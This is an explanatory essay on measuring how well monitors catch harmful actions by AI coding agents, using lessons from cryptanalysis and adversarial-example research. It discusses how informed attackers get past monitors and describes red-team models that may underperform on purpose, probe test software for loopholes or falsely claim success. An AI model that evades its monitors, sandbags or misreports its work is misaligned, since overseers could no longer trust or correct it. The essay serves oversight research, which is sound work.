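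An attack that exists only on paper is weaker evidence than a collision because the estimate of the work it requires can be wrong. In 2009, three researchers announced an attack on SHA-1 that they estimated would take $2^{52}$ operations, then withdrew it after finding a mistake in the estimate. But a credible paper attack is reason enough to start replacing an algorithm. NIST, the American standards agency, deprecated SHA-1 in 2011, six years before anyone had a collision. SHA-1 was still widely used in 2017, and Stevens and colleagues give as a key reason that finding an actual collision had seemed impractical.

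Most red-team results about monitors are attacks on paper in this sense, since the red team works in a copy of the company's systems where its attacks cause no real harm. A company that waits for a real incident before accepting that its monitor has a weakness would repeat the mistake of the people who kept using SHA-1.

### The matching claim for a monitor

For a monitor, the attacker's goal might be to complete any harmful action on an agreed list before someone stops it. The attacker's access is what the red team knows about the overseer and how many practice runs it gets. Instead of a security level in bits, the company can claim a miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate that is low enough for its reviewers to keep up with the alerts.

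Suppose, in an invented example, that the company now has many coding agents that together take a million actions a day. The monitor gives each action a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. At the current threshold, it flags 0.1% of harmless actions, or about 1,000 a day, and misses 5% of the red team's attacks. The company has enough reviewers for only 200 alerts a day.

If the reviewers pick 200 of the 1,000 alerts at random, they read one in five flagged attacks. The monitor flags 95% of attacks, so the reviewers see only 19% of all attacks. The company can instead raise the threshold until the monitor produces 200 alerts a day, but then it misses more attacks. The number of extra misses depends on how the scores are distributed.

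As a simple model, suppose the scores of harmless actions and the scores of the red team's attacks follow bell curves of the same width, with the attacks centered higher up the scale. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% puts the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the average harmless action. A miss rate of 5% puts it 1.64 below the average attack, so the two averages are 4.73 apart. To cut the false-alarm rate to 0.02%, or 200 alerts a day, the company has to raise the threshold to 3.54 above the average harmless action. That is only 1.19 below the average attack, so about 12% of attacks score too low to raise an alert.

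| Threshold | Alerts a day | Attacks flagged | Alerts read | Attacks that reach a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.09 | 1,000 | 95% | 20%, at random | 19% |
| 3.54 | 200 | 88% | 100% | 88% |

The higher threshold more than doubles the monitor's miss rate but makes the overseer far better. Reading the 200 alerts with the highest scores would have the same effect. If the company published only the 5% figure, it would be describing a setting that produces more alerts than its reviewers can read.

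It makes sense to settle the false-alarm rate before measuring the misses. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) worked in roughly this order when it built a monitor to catch models cheating in its own tests. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much it missed by running it on cases of cheating identified by hand. AISI presents the resulting counts as lower bounds, which is sensible because the monitor may do worse on cheating that people also find hard to spot.

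Now suppose that a better red team produces attacks that score one standard deviation lower on average. With the same monitor and reviewers, the miss rate rises from 5% to 26% at the old threshold and from 12% to 42% at the new one. The effect can be large in practice too. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on the attack policy. A miss rate therefore depends on both the monitor and the attack policy, so a claim that doesn't name the policy is too vague to test.

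### Miss rates and bits are different units

Translating the miss rate into bits can be misleading, because it makes the monitor look useless next to a 128-bit cipher. An attacker who succeeds once in $2^n$ tries faces $n$ bits of security, so a miss rate of 5%, or one in 20, would correspond to about 4.3 bits.

But a failed attempt has very different consequences for the two attackers. Someone who wants to guess a cipher key can intercept one message and work on it in private. After $2^{40}$ wrong guesses, about a trillion, nobody else knows about the attack, though the chance of having found a 128-bit key by then is only $2^{-88}$. An agent has to act on the company's own systems, and if reviewers respond properly to alerts, it may not get another attempt after the first one that is detected.

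A bank card is a better comparison. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, or about 13 bits, which is far too few for a cipher key. It works tolerably well because the bank blocks the card after three wrong guesses, so a thief who guesses at random has a 0.03% chance of success. Without the block, a thief who tried one PIN a second could try them all in under three hours. Most of the protection comes from the response to a failed attempt, for a monitor as well as for a bank card.

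The risk that comes with a 5% miss rate therefore depends on the response:

- If the company shuts the agent down at the first alert, and one unnoticed action is enough for serious harm, a determined agent succeeds 5% of the time.
- If the harm takes five separate actions, all of which have to go unnoticed, and the monitor's errors are independent, the agent succeeds about once in three million tries.
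- If reviewers dismiss the alerts and the agent tries 20 times, it gets at least one action through with probability $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

One in three million is surely far too optimistic, since the errors are unlikely to be independent. But even a much more cautious figure would leave a very wide range, even though the miss rate is 5% throughout. A company that claims a miss rate should also say what happens after an alert, and how quickly.

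A security claim about a cipher covers even the attacker's best strategy, whereas a monitor's measured miss rate is an average over the attacks the red team happened to try.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) shows that average performance can reveal little about the worst case. Suppose a system fails on one input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, so the test almost never distinguishes this system from one that never fails. But the difference may be decisive for an attacker who can deliberately find the input that causes the failure.

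### Give the attacker too much knowledge

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the equipment and learns how it works. Only the key should have to stay secret. Cryptographers still follow *Kerckhoffs's principle*, partly because designs tend to leak and partly because changing a key is much easier than redesigning a cipher.

Carlini and colleagues recommend the same principle for testing defences in machine learning. Testers should assume the attacker knows everything about how the defence works. A defence that survives this attacker also survives one who knows less, but the reverse doesn't hold. Defenders may keep a small secret if they can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system.

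A company might have its reviewers read a few randomly chosen unflagged transcripts each day. The selection is a legitimate secret because the company draws a new one every day, and nobody can predict it from earlier ones. The monitor's written instructions are a poor secret because the company would have to write and test new ones after every leak, and anyone who sees which actions lead to an alert learns something about them.

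The case for Kerckhoffs's principle is stronger for a coding agent than for most attackers. The agent works on the company's own systems, which may hold the monitor's code, and the company may have built the monitor from a similar model. Nobody can therefore be very confident about what the agent knows. Giving the red team the monitor, its instructions and its threshold covers all the possibilities.

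Testing with an informed red team can make the monitor look worse than it is, because the real agent may know very little. The company could test with both an informed red team and an uninformed one, and publish both results. If the monitor misses 5% of attacks from the uninformed team and 30% from the informed one, the difference indicates how much the company relies on secrecy. The company can then decide whether its secrets are safe enough to rely on that much, and who should have access to them.

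Kerckhoffs's principle gives the attacker knowledge but not unlimited powers. A *threat model* lists the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and Carlini and colleagues insist on one because a claim without it is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. They also ask attackers to respect it. If a defence is claimed to withstand changes to an image up to a certain size, someone who defeats it with larger changes has learned something useful but hasn't broken it. Likewise, if the red team does its damage in a part of the company's systems that the monitor doesn't read, the claimed miss rate still stands, but the claim about coverage fails, which may be a more urgent problem for the company than a weak monitor.

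### What happened to the image-classifier defences

Machine learning also has a long record of claims that failed against stronger attackers. These claims were about defences against *adversarial examples*, which are usually pictures altered very slightly so that an image classifier mislabels them. Many researchers have proposed such defences, tested them and reported that they worked, and others have then retested them.

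In the best-known retest, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined all nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference, that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model but had no mathematical proof. Staying within the threat model stated for each defence, the attacks broke six completely and one partly, while the other two held.

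The original tests were misleading. They used standard attacks, which search for a harmful change to a picture by following the gradient, a measure of how small changes to the picture affect the classifier's error. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient useless, some of them unintentionally. The attacks therefore missed harmful pictures that still existed, and the inventors wrongly concluded that there were few left to find.

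One team reported that its model still classified 80% of pictures correctly under attack. In the retest the figure was 30%, lower than an older method had achieved without the new defence. Another team had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out an attack of that kind and reduced the model's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

Both defences that held used *adversarial training*, which means training the classifier to label attacked pictures correctly. Their inventors had also tested them with strong attacks and claimed only what those tests supported. The accuracy figures were low but roughly correct, at 47% for one model and about 15% for the other, which was tested against smaller changes to the pictures.

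The obvious remedy was to demand *adaptive attacks*, which testers design for a particular defence after it is finished. Almost no defence papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues retested thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and got past all of them.

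They needed no new techniques for this. The inventors mostly had the right tools but used them badly, often by reusing an adaptive attack that had defeated an earlier defence with too few changes. In one case, Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious because two standard attacks that normally perform about equally well gave very different results. They found that the inventors' code omitted a step from the usual attack. The same faulty code was also part of the defence.

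The most worrying case for anyone who evaluates monitors is a set of detectors that reject suspicious images. The inventors stated their claim in the form recommended above, a success rate at a fixed false-alarm rate of 5%, but tested it with an attack partly aimed at something that didn't help it succeed. A better-aimed attack at the same false-alarm rate cut the accuracy of one version from 30% to 11% and of another from 55% to 37%. Tramèr and colleagues had at first thought that the inventors had done everything right and that the defence would survive.

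Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so the results don't show that all such defences fail. All thirteen had also passed their inventors' own tests, since researchers rarely publish a defence they have just broken. But a company that deploys a monitor after its own red team has failed to beat it has selected in the same way. The record suggests that passing such a test is weak evidence of security, even when the testers are competent and know they should adapt their attack.

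Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to the inventors of all thirteen defences. One team didn't reply, and all the others agreed that the attacks worked. They could agree because the claims were precise enough to determine whether an attack had succeeded.

### Turn the lessons into a testable claim

Athalye and colleagues ended their paper with advice on testing defences, much of which also applies to monitors. They recommend a final adaptive attack after the last change to a defence, for the same reason that researchers hold out some data to test a finished model. If the company adjusts its monitor to catch the red team's attacks, those attacks are no longer a fair test, and the red team has to develop new ones with knowledge of the new version.

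They also advise testers to combine attacks case by case. Suppose a red team tries three attack policies on the same 100 tasks, and each gets past the monitor on ten. Reporting only the best policy would give a success rate of 10%. But if the three succeed on different tasks, an agent that could pick the right policy for each task would succeed on 30%.

Their example of a good claim includes an accuracy, a limit on how much the attacker may change the picture, and the attacker's access to the model. For the company with a million actions a day, a comparable claim might be that the monitor raises at most 200 alerts a day on ordinary work and misses at most 12% of actions on an agreed list of harms, and that a person stops the agent within an hour of an alert. The claim would also include the red team's access to the monitor's instructions and threshold, and to unlimited practice runs. The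 claim is worth testing because any of these numbers could turn out to be wrong.

### What evaluators concluded in 2025 and 2026

More systematic testing has confirmed the pattern for image classifiers. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein ran a standard set of four attacks against more than 50 defended models, according to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field. They found lower accuracy than the inventors had reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. An automated set of attacks is therefore a useful minimum, but it cannot replace an attack designed for the defence, since Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences they studied.

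Defences have improved somewhat, but all have weaknesses. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still withstands adaptive attacks, but it is impractical for large models and gives little protection against kinds of attack not included in the training. Some defences are provably robust, but typically only against input changes too small for a person to notice.

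The original mistake also recurs in neighbouring fields, including research on defences against attacks that reconstruct a model's private training pictures. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (October 2026, eight years after the ICLR retest) finds that testers had been using fixed attacks with fixed settings and judging the reconstructed pictures with a single classifier. When the attacks adapt, the defences leak substantially more than their inventors had thought.

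Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the move to language models has made defences harder to test. With images, everyone could agree on how large a change to permit and what counted as a wrong label. With a language model, the attacker can write almost anything, and people disagree about which outputs are harmful. Testers often use another model to judge the outputs. A defence that contains a filter similar to that judge can get a nearly perfect score even though the filter and the judge miss the same harmful outputs. Companies also update their models without notice, so a second team may be unable to repeat the first team's test.

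Some of these problems are less serious for monitors. A company can define harm concretely for a coding agent, for instance as any deletion of a backup or change to a server's permissions. It can also freeze a version of its own monitor and let several teams attack it. The attacker's freedom is harder to limit, since an agent that writes code has as many options as a model that writes text.

### When the red team is only a stand-in

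A cryptographic claim doesn't need to name an attacker, because it covers every attacker limited to fewer than $2^n$ steps. But a test of the claim depends on who attacks. Academic cryptanalysts stand in for intelligence agencies, which may be better at cryptanalysis and don't publish their results. When a monitor is tested, the red team stands in for an untrusted model, and it can be a poor substitute in two ways.

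A red team may be less able than the agent it stands in for. People hired to play the agent may know the company's systems less well than the agent does, and an older model may attack less skilfully than the new one the company is about to deploy. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how well AI systems could break image-classifier defences, a job usually done by experts. The system that did best on exercise-style defences broke 75% of them but only 13% of the defences from real research code. A stronger model broke 21% of the real defences but only 54% of the exercises. The percentages are probably out of date, because models have improved a great deal since March 2025. But the system that did better on the exercises did worse on the real defences, which is a reason not to judge a red team by its results on practice problems.

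Human experts may still be better at some of this work. Rando and colleagues report that people outperformed automated attacks at finding the worst inputs for language models. They consider this a step backwards from earlier work on images, where a program could reliably find the worst input. For now, a red team that combines people with the most capable model available seems safer than either alone.

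The company can partly make up for weaker attackers by giving them advantages the real agent won't have, such as the monitor's instructions and unlimited practice. But there is no fixed amount of knowledge that makes up for a given lack of skill. An informed but mediocre red team might do better or worse than a highly skilled but uninformed agent, and the miss rate alone doesn't show which.

The other danger is that the red team is a capable model that doesn't try. This is obvious when a model at first declines to search for an attack, and nobody would count the refusal as evidence that the monitor works. A half-hearted attempt is much harder to recognise. The model may be reluctant to plan sabotage even on request because of its training, or it may recognise the test and do badly on purpose.

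Work on image classifiers suggests some checks. Athalye and colleagues list signs that an attack is failing because the attack itself is flawed. One is that the attacker sometimes fails even when allowed to change the image without limit, which should guarantee success. Another is that an attacker who can see inside the model does worse than one who cannot.

A company can look for the same signs in its red team. It can first switch the monitor off and ask the model to carry out the harmful tasks openly. If the model still fails at many of them, its failures with the monitor on are weak evidence about the monitor. The company can also compare the informed and uninformed red teams, because extra knowledge shouldn't make an attacker worse. If the informed team misses opportunities that the uninformed one found, it isn't making full use of what it knows.

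Passing these checks doesn't prove that the model tried its hardest. A model can do the harmful tasks well in the open and still put little effort into hiding them, and it could hold back equally in both comparisons. AISI regards it as an unsolved problem to show that synthetic attacks represent the harm an agent would do in deployment. Until someone solves it, anyone who claims a miss rate should also report which red team produced it, which model played the agent, and how the team got that model to attack.

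## Record the search effort

Even a skilled red team's failure means little if the team spent only an afternoon on the attack. Suppose the company considers it equally likely that its monitor has a serious blind spot and that it has none. A red team then searches and finds nothing. If the search had a 90% chance of finding any blind spot that exists, the probability that there is one falls from 50% to

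$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5} \approx 9\%$$

If the search had just a 10% chance, the probability falls only slightly, to 47%. The red team would report no successful attacks in either case.

Nobody can observe that chance directly, but it depends on things the company can record, such as how long the team searched and with what tools. Cryptographers have mostly measured scrutiny in years, without knowing how many people studied a scheme in that time or what they tried. This began to change in 2026, when AI models found new attacks on serious cryptographic schemes. Logs show what a model did and bills show what it cost to run, so we can now sometimes quantify the effort behind an attack.

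### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Its designers entered it in a NIST competition. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) lists it among the schemes that advanced in May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation.

HAWK uses a *lattice*, a regular grid of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The public key is a disguised description of a very simple grid, and the private key undoes the disguise. An attacker can recover a working key by finding the shortest arrows between grid points. By a common rule of thumb, one such search in $\beta$ dimensions takes about $2^{0.292\beta}$ steps, so halving the dimension also halves the number of bits of security.

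Van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved that an attacker could do this using a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the grid. They didn't have such a symmetry, and they presented their work as support for HAWK's revised security assumptions.

Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by Anthropic, found one the following year. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, describe the attack in three steps:

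1. The attacker uses the public key to compute a second, smaller lattice.
2. The missing symmetry is one of the shortest arrows in this lattice, so the attacker searches for those.
3. The attacker uses the symmetry to recover a working private key, by the method of van Gent and Pulles.

For HAWK-512, one of the two versions proposed for real use, the search dimension falls from 452 to 257. By the rule of thumb, a single search then takes $2^{75}$ steps instead of $2^{132}$. The table gives estimates for the whole attack.

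| Version | Purpose | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Practice target for cryptanalysts | $2^{64}$ | $2^{38}$ |
| HAWK-512 | Real use | $2^{150}$ | $2^{108}$ |
| HAWK-1024 | Real use | $2^{288}$ | $2^{182}$ |

The figures for the two larger versions count elementary logic operations, while those for HAWK-256 use a different unit. The new figures for the larger versions are upper limits, because the proof allows for millions of searches. With the designers' less cautious method, Straznickas and Weis get about $2^{81}$ and $2^{147}$. The attack on these versions is still impractical by either estimate, and they haven't tried it.

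They did run the attack on HAWK-256. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic's program should recover a key in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The drop from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$ is a factor of about 67 million, so the earlier attack would have taken roughly 28,000 years on the same server.

Anthropic shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June 2026 and published it on 28 July. The HAWK team withdrew the scheme the next day, having had weeks to consider the attack. The team confirmed the result and explained that the obvious repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would make HAWK uncompetitive.

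### What 60 hours bought

The search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Several copies of the model worked together, reading the literature and running experiments. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. One copy rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another copy working on the same idea found a way to use it.

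HAWK had by then survived two years and two rounds of expert review. But Matthew Green points out on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. It extended well-known tools, and its main merit was applying them much more thoroughly. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) likewise observes that the HAWK team already knew most of the attack's ingredients.

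In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), van Gent says that he and Pulles had been one small step short. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, thinks that finding the right direction is harder than taking the last step, and notes that a person reached similar results later the same week.

Two years of review had not fully explored a direction that experts had already pointed out. That figure covers all review of any part of HAWK, so it doesn't show how long anyone had spent looking for this symmetry, which may have been a few weeks or almost no time.

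The $100,000 is also the price of a search that succeeded. Anthropic reports smaller gains against several other ciphers but doesn't say how many searches found nothing. If only one in ten searches at that price leads to a major attack, finding one costs about $1 million on average. A red team that records only its successful attempts would make its monitor look easier to beat than it is, while stopping early has the opposite effect.

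### A search that nearly stopped too soon

Anthropic's other main result is about AES, probably the most studied cipher in the world. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and cryptanalysts often attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin the full cipher has.

The first runs found nothing. The model reported that "there's nothing easy to find; this is the most-studied block cipher in existence". The researcher replied that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and so don't try. The model then rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas and made some progress against six rounds of the cipher.

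The researcher next asked for an attack on seven rounds and sent three more substantive messages over three days. They first told the model to stop looking for simple attacks, then turned down its proposal to switch to a different cipher, and finally repeated that easy results were not the goal. Three days later the model found its main idea. It completed the attack after a few more days and a total of a billion output tokens (word fragments). This search also cost about $100,000.

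The attack improves on one from 2013 that uses a *meet-in-the-middle* method. The attacker computes forward from the input and backward from the output, and looks for a match in the middle using a huge table. At one stage of the older attack, the attacker had to look up all 256 possible values of an unknown byte. The model found a fingerprint that stays the same whatever the byte is, so one lookup is enough. This fingerprint takes longer to compute, but the model also found savings elsewhere. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster, depending on the measure.

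The attack is still far from practical because it needs $2^{105}$ chosen inputs, all encrypted under one key. The machine from the earlier examples, which does a billion billion operations a second, would take about 1.3 million years to encrypt them. Green puts the remaining work at $2^{89}$ cipher operations, or about 20 years on that machine. The speed-up applies to this smaller part, so the data requirement is as impractical as before.

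For anyone who runs a red team, the first runs matter more than the final attack. In those runs the model found nothing against reduced AES, but it later improved the attack on the same cipher, so the early failure was mostly evidence of a poor search. If the researcher had stopped after the first runs, Anthropic could truthfully have reported that one of the most capable models in the world had attacked reduced AES and found nothing, and readers would have taken this as evidence that AES is strong.

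The model's pessimism was reasonable, since two decades of expert work had made easy gains unlikely, but the model relied on it instead of searching. A red team's notes should therefore distinguish ideas the team tried without success from ideas it dropped because they seemed hopeless. If the team dropped most of its ideas untried, it did little searching, however many hours it worked.

A published log can help others judge how thorough a search was. Anthropic (2026) released a rewritten log for part of the AES work, which keeps every action but summarises the programs and their output. A company should also keep the original log, because a summary can make a half-hearted attempt look thorough.

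### Checking a claimed attack

A model that has been pressed for results until it learns to always report something may report something wrong. Green finds that models are much better at producing results that look real than at producing real ones, so somebody has to check which results are real.

The HAWK attack was easy to check. The program recovers a key, signs a message with it and checks the signature with the official software, so anyone with a large enough server can repeat the test. Nobody can run the AES attack in full, so the researchers ran a complete attack on a much smaller cipher with a 24-bit key, measured parts of the real attack and projected from those measurements how much computation the full attack would take.

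The model took about a week to find the AES attack, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) reports that the two, Nasr and Carlini, spent several hundred hours on the work, including writing the paper. They weren't cryptographers and had to learn much of the subject as they went, so specialists might have been faster. Even after this work, Green isn't sure how much of the speed-up would remain if someone worked out every detail.

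The same difference shows up in Anthropic's later work. Mythos Preview found an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. Anthropic was still studying this result in July but was much more confident in it. The attack runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, so the researchers can check whether it recovers the key.

HAWK also had a false alarm. In June 2026, a month before the real attack, four researchers published a paper conjecturing a far more damaging attack, whose running time would grow only polynomially with the size of the key. The conjecture depended on four unproven assumptions, and the researchers were careful not to claim to have broken HAWK. Saarinen tested it with the help of two AI models, using perhaps a few hundred prompts over 48 hours.

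In a toy version with dimension 8, a crucial step worked in 17 of 2,467 trials. In dimension 16, it worked in none of 51. This is weak evidence that the success rate fell, because at the dimension-8 rate there was a 70% chance of seeing no successes in 51 trials. Stronger evidence came from a number that largely determines how often the step succeeds. It grew about 360-fold when the dimension doubled, far too fast to be consistent with the claimed amount of computation. Saarinen traced the problem to the fourth assumption, and Cong Ling, a co-author of the paper, later acknowledged that the assumption was invalid.

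HAWK faced two claimed attacks within about five weeks. One failed and the other ended its candidacy, a difference that a simple count of claimed attacks would not have shown.

Red teams that test monitors will mostly find attacks they can rerun. The team can repeat an attack on new tasks, confirm from the system's logs that the harm took place, and check whether the monitor raised an alert. More general claims, such as that the monitor is weak against a whole category of harm, are harder to confirm. The company should budget for confirming findings, because unconfirmed ones are of little use for repairing the monitor or estimating its miss rate.

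### What 191 schemes show about effort

A few spectacular attacks can't tell us how often a search finds a weakness that is there. Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026), in *CryptanalysisBench*, offer better evidence. They collected 191 cryptographic schemes, most of them unsuccessful entries in four NIST competitions, and gave each of five AI models two hours per task. The benchmark has three parts:

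- *Tier 1* contains 49 schemes with known practical attacks.
- *Tier 2* contains 142 schemes for which, with four exceptions, they found no published practical attack. The models attack each at full strength and, in most cases, in three weakened versions.
- *The challenge set* contains widely used ciphers, weakened just enough that an attack is known on paper but nobody could run it. Seven-round AES is one of them.

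A model must submit a program that carries out its attack without further help. A separate system holds the secret keys and answers only the queries the rules allow. To confirm a success, the evaluators run the program again with new secrets. When the attacker only has to tell two cases apart, a guess is right half the time, so the program must win at least 17 of 20 games, which guessing would achieve about once in 800 tries.

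The table gives the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of two attempts, and the results of a longer test of the strongest model, Claude Mythos 5. Fluri and colleagues report no rates for the challenge set, which they include as a long-term target.

| Model and time limit | Tier 1 | Tier 2, easy | Tier 2, medium | Tier 2, hard | Tier 2, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, 2 hours | 65% | 14% | 9% | 9% | 4% |
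| Claude Opus 4.8, 2 hours | 73% | 22% | 14% | 7% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 2 hours | 76% | 17% | 9% | 8% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5, 2 hours | 76% | 19% | 11% | 9% | 7% |
| Claude Mythos 5, 2 hours | 86% | 36% | 24% | 17% | 9% |
| Claude Mythos 5, 16 hours | 96% | 49% | 31% | 23% | 16% |

The first tier tests the attackers, because every scheme in it has a weakness that someone could have found. SIKE, for example, reached the fourth round of a NIST competition before researchers broke it completely, with an attack that takes about an hour on a laptop. None of the five models broke it within two hours, but with a limit of 16 hours, Mythos 5 broke it after 8.9. Someone who knew only about the two-hour attempts might have thought SIKE was secure.

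The longer time limit turned 57 failures in Tier 2 into successes. In about 49 of these, the two-hour run had already located the weakness but ran out of time to build a working attack. A red team that reports only successes would leave out these unfinished attacks, although they are probably the most useful part of the notes for the company.

These rates could in principle supply the number missing from the calculation at the start of this section. If a monitor's weaknesses were as easy to find as those in Tier 1, a search as good as the two-hour run would find 86% of them. But the schemes in Tier 1 are there because someone had already broken them, and the models may have memorized some of the published attacks, so the chance of finding an unknown weakness is surely lower.

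Fluri and colleagues checked this with AIMer, a signature scheme whose best attack was published in May 2026, after the training data of every model they tested ended. They gave six models a setting where the attacker sees one secret used with many different public values. The attack gets easier as the number of values grows. Some models succeeded with 25 or more values, using simpler methods than the published one. None succeeded with 15, although the published method needs only about an hour of computing there, and none rediscovered that method with any number of values. Six models can therefore all miss the same attack, and adding a person may help more than adding a seventh model.

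Recorded hours can also overstate the effort. Most models concluded that the full-strength schemes were secure and spent the rest of their time looking for loopholes in the test software. None of that time is evidence about the cipher. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model that Fluri and colleagues tested separately, often declared success after submitting something that wasn't an attack.

The five models together broke 14 schemes at full strength. Only two had a flaw in the design. Two others had a specification that allowed an insecure version, and the remaining ten had bugs in the published code. A company should also sort its red team's successes by cause, recording software faults that hid actions from the monitor separately from errors in the monitor's judgement.

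### A record for the monitor's red team

The table below lists what a monitor red team should write down. The middle column shows how much we know about the HAWK search, and the last column is an invented example for the company with the coding agents.

| Entry | The HAWK search | The monitor's red team |
|---|---|---|
| People | One researcher without expertise in lattices | Four testers, one of whom helped build the monitor |
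| Hours | About 60 hours with several copies of the model | 600 hours of the testers' time over five weeks, 150 of them on setting up |
| Models | Claude Mythos Preview | The coding agent's own model, and another that refused a third of the tasks |
| Compute | About $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Access | The published design, research papers and mathematical software | The monitor's instructions and threshold, with unlimited practice runs |
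| Kinds of weakness considered | Symmetries of the lattice, after a broad reading of the literature | Gaps in coverage, misjudged actions and reviewers' mistakes, but not failures of the alert system |
| Findings near the end | A person reached similar results the same week | Two new kinds of weakness in the last week |
| Confirmation | The official software accepted a signature made with the recovered key | The team repeated each attack on 20 new tasks and checked the logs for harm |

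The invented record shows how limited the search was, which the company can't learn from the miss rate. The testers spent only 450 hours on attacks, and one of them may share the blind spots of the people who built the monitor. Nobody examined the alert system, so the record contains no evidence about it. The entry for kinds of weakness should name only broad categories, which are enough to show what the team left out but give little help to an attacker who reads them.

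Model refusals belong in the record too. Fluri and colleagues couldn't test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because their safeguards blocked the work. If a company's red team has the same problem, its strongest available model may have contributed nothing, and a record that lists only the model's name wouldn't show this.

The entry about late findings might have been a useful warning in HAWK's case. In 2024, researchers broke one of the scheme's original assumptions, and the designers changed it. Van Gent and Pulles published their conditional attack in 2025. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) refuted a claim that HAWK had certain extra security properties. Ducas counts three or four earlier attacks that came very close to succeeding. None of this proved that a serious attack would follow, and NIST asked for more analysis of HAWK's assumptions when it let the scheme through.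 But anyone who counted only successful breaks would have found none until July.

Suppose two red teams each spend 600 hours over five weeks and find six kinds of weakness, all of which the company repairs. The first team finds five in the first week, one in the second and none in the last three. The second team finds about one a week until the last week, when it finds two. Because the second team was still finding weaknesses when its time ran out, the company should expect more and extend the search.

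The first team's three weeks without a finding are reassuring only if the team kept working as hard and trying new ideas. The AES search also found nothing at first, because the model had concluded there was nothing to find. The company therefore needs a record of the hours worked and ideas tried each week, as well as the date of each finding.

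## Turn the results into an estimate

Suppose the red team made 300 attempts and the monitor flagged every one. The measured miss rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. A monitor that misses one attack in 1,000 would produce the same result about three times in four. The company can still calculate how high the true rate could be before this result becomes surprising.

### No misses in 300 attempts

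If the true miss rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the monitor flags all $n$ of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians often treat a result as surprising when its probability is below 5%, so the highest rate that still fits the record satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

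$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 1% after 300 attempts with no misses and 0.1% after 3,000, so lowering it tenfold takes ten times as many attempts. A single miss among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The attempts have to be independent. If the testers made their 300 attempts by rewording ten ideas, and the monitor reacts to every version of an idea in the same way, the company has only ten independent trials and the bound is 26%.

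The bound also covers only attacks generated by the red team's attack policy, so an agent that favours attacks that policy rarely or never produces could succeed far more than 1% of the time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) similarly cautions that when an evaluation finds no risk, this does not show that the risk is low.

A red team may need to try even a single attack many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five language models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they randomly sampled 10,000 replies to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of them. A monitor built from a language model may also judge the same action differently from one run to the next. If it does, a red team that tries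 each attack once will mostly miss the unusual verdicts that an agent with thousands of opportunities may eventually get.

### Count the kinds seen only once

Most red teams do find something, and the pattern of their findings is evidence about what they haven't found. Suppose the testers have confirmed 40 attacks that the monitor missed and sorted them by the kind of weakness each one exploited. Some kinds came up many times, but eight came up only once.

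Now pick one of the 40 findings at random and imagine that the team made it last. It would have been of a new kind only if no other finding shares its kind, which is true of eight findings out of 40. The chance that the next finding is of a new kind is therefore about

$$\frac{8}{40} = 20\%$$

This is the *Good–Turing estimate*, which comes from codebreaking. I. J. Good published it in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park (*Besting Good–Turing*, 2025).

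The 20% is the chance that the next finding will be a new kind of weakness, not the chance that the next attempt will reveal one. If the team needed 2,000 attempts to make its 40 findings, the chance per attempt is 8 in 2,000, or 0.4%. The estimate also doesn't show how many kinds remain. The missing 20% could be one fairly common kind or hundreds of rare ones, and any of them could be more serious than everything found so far.

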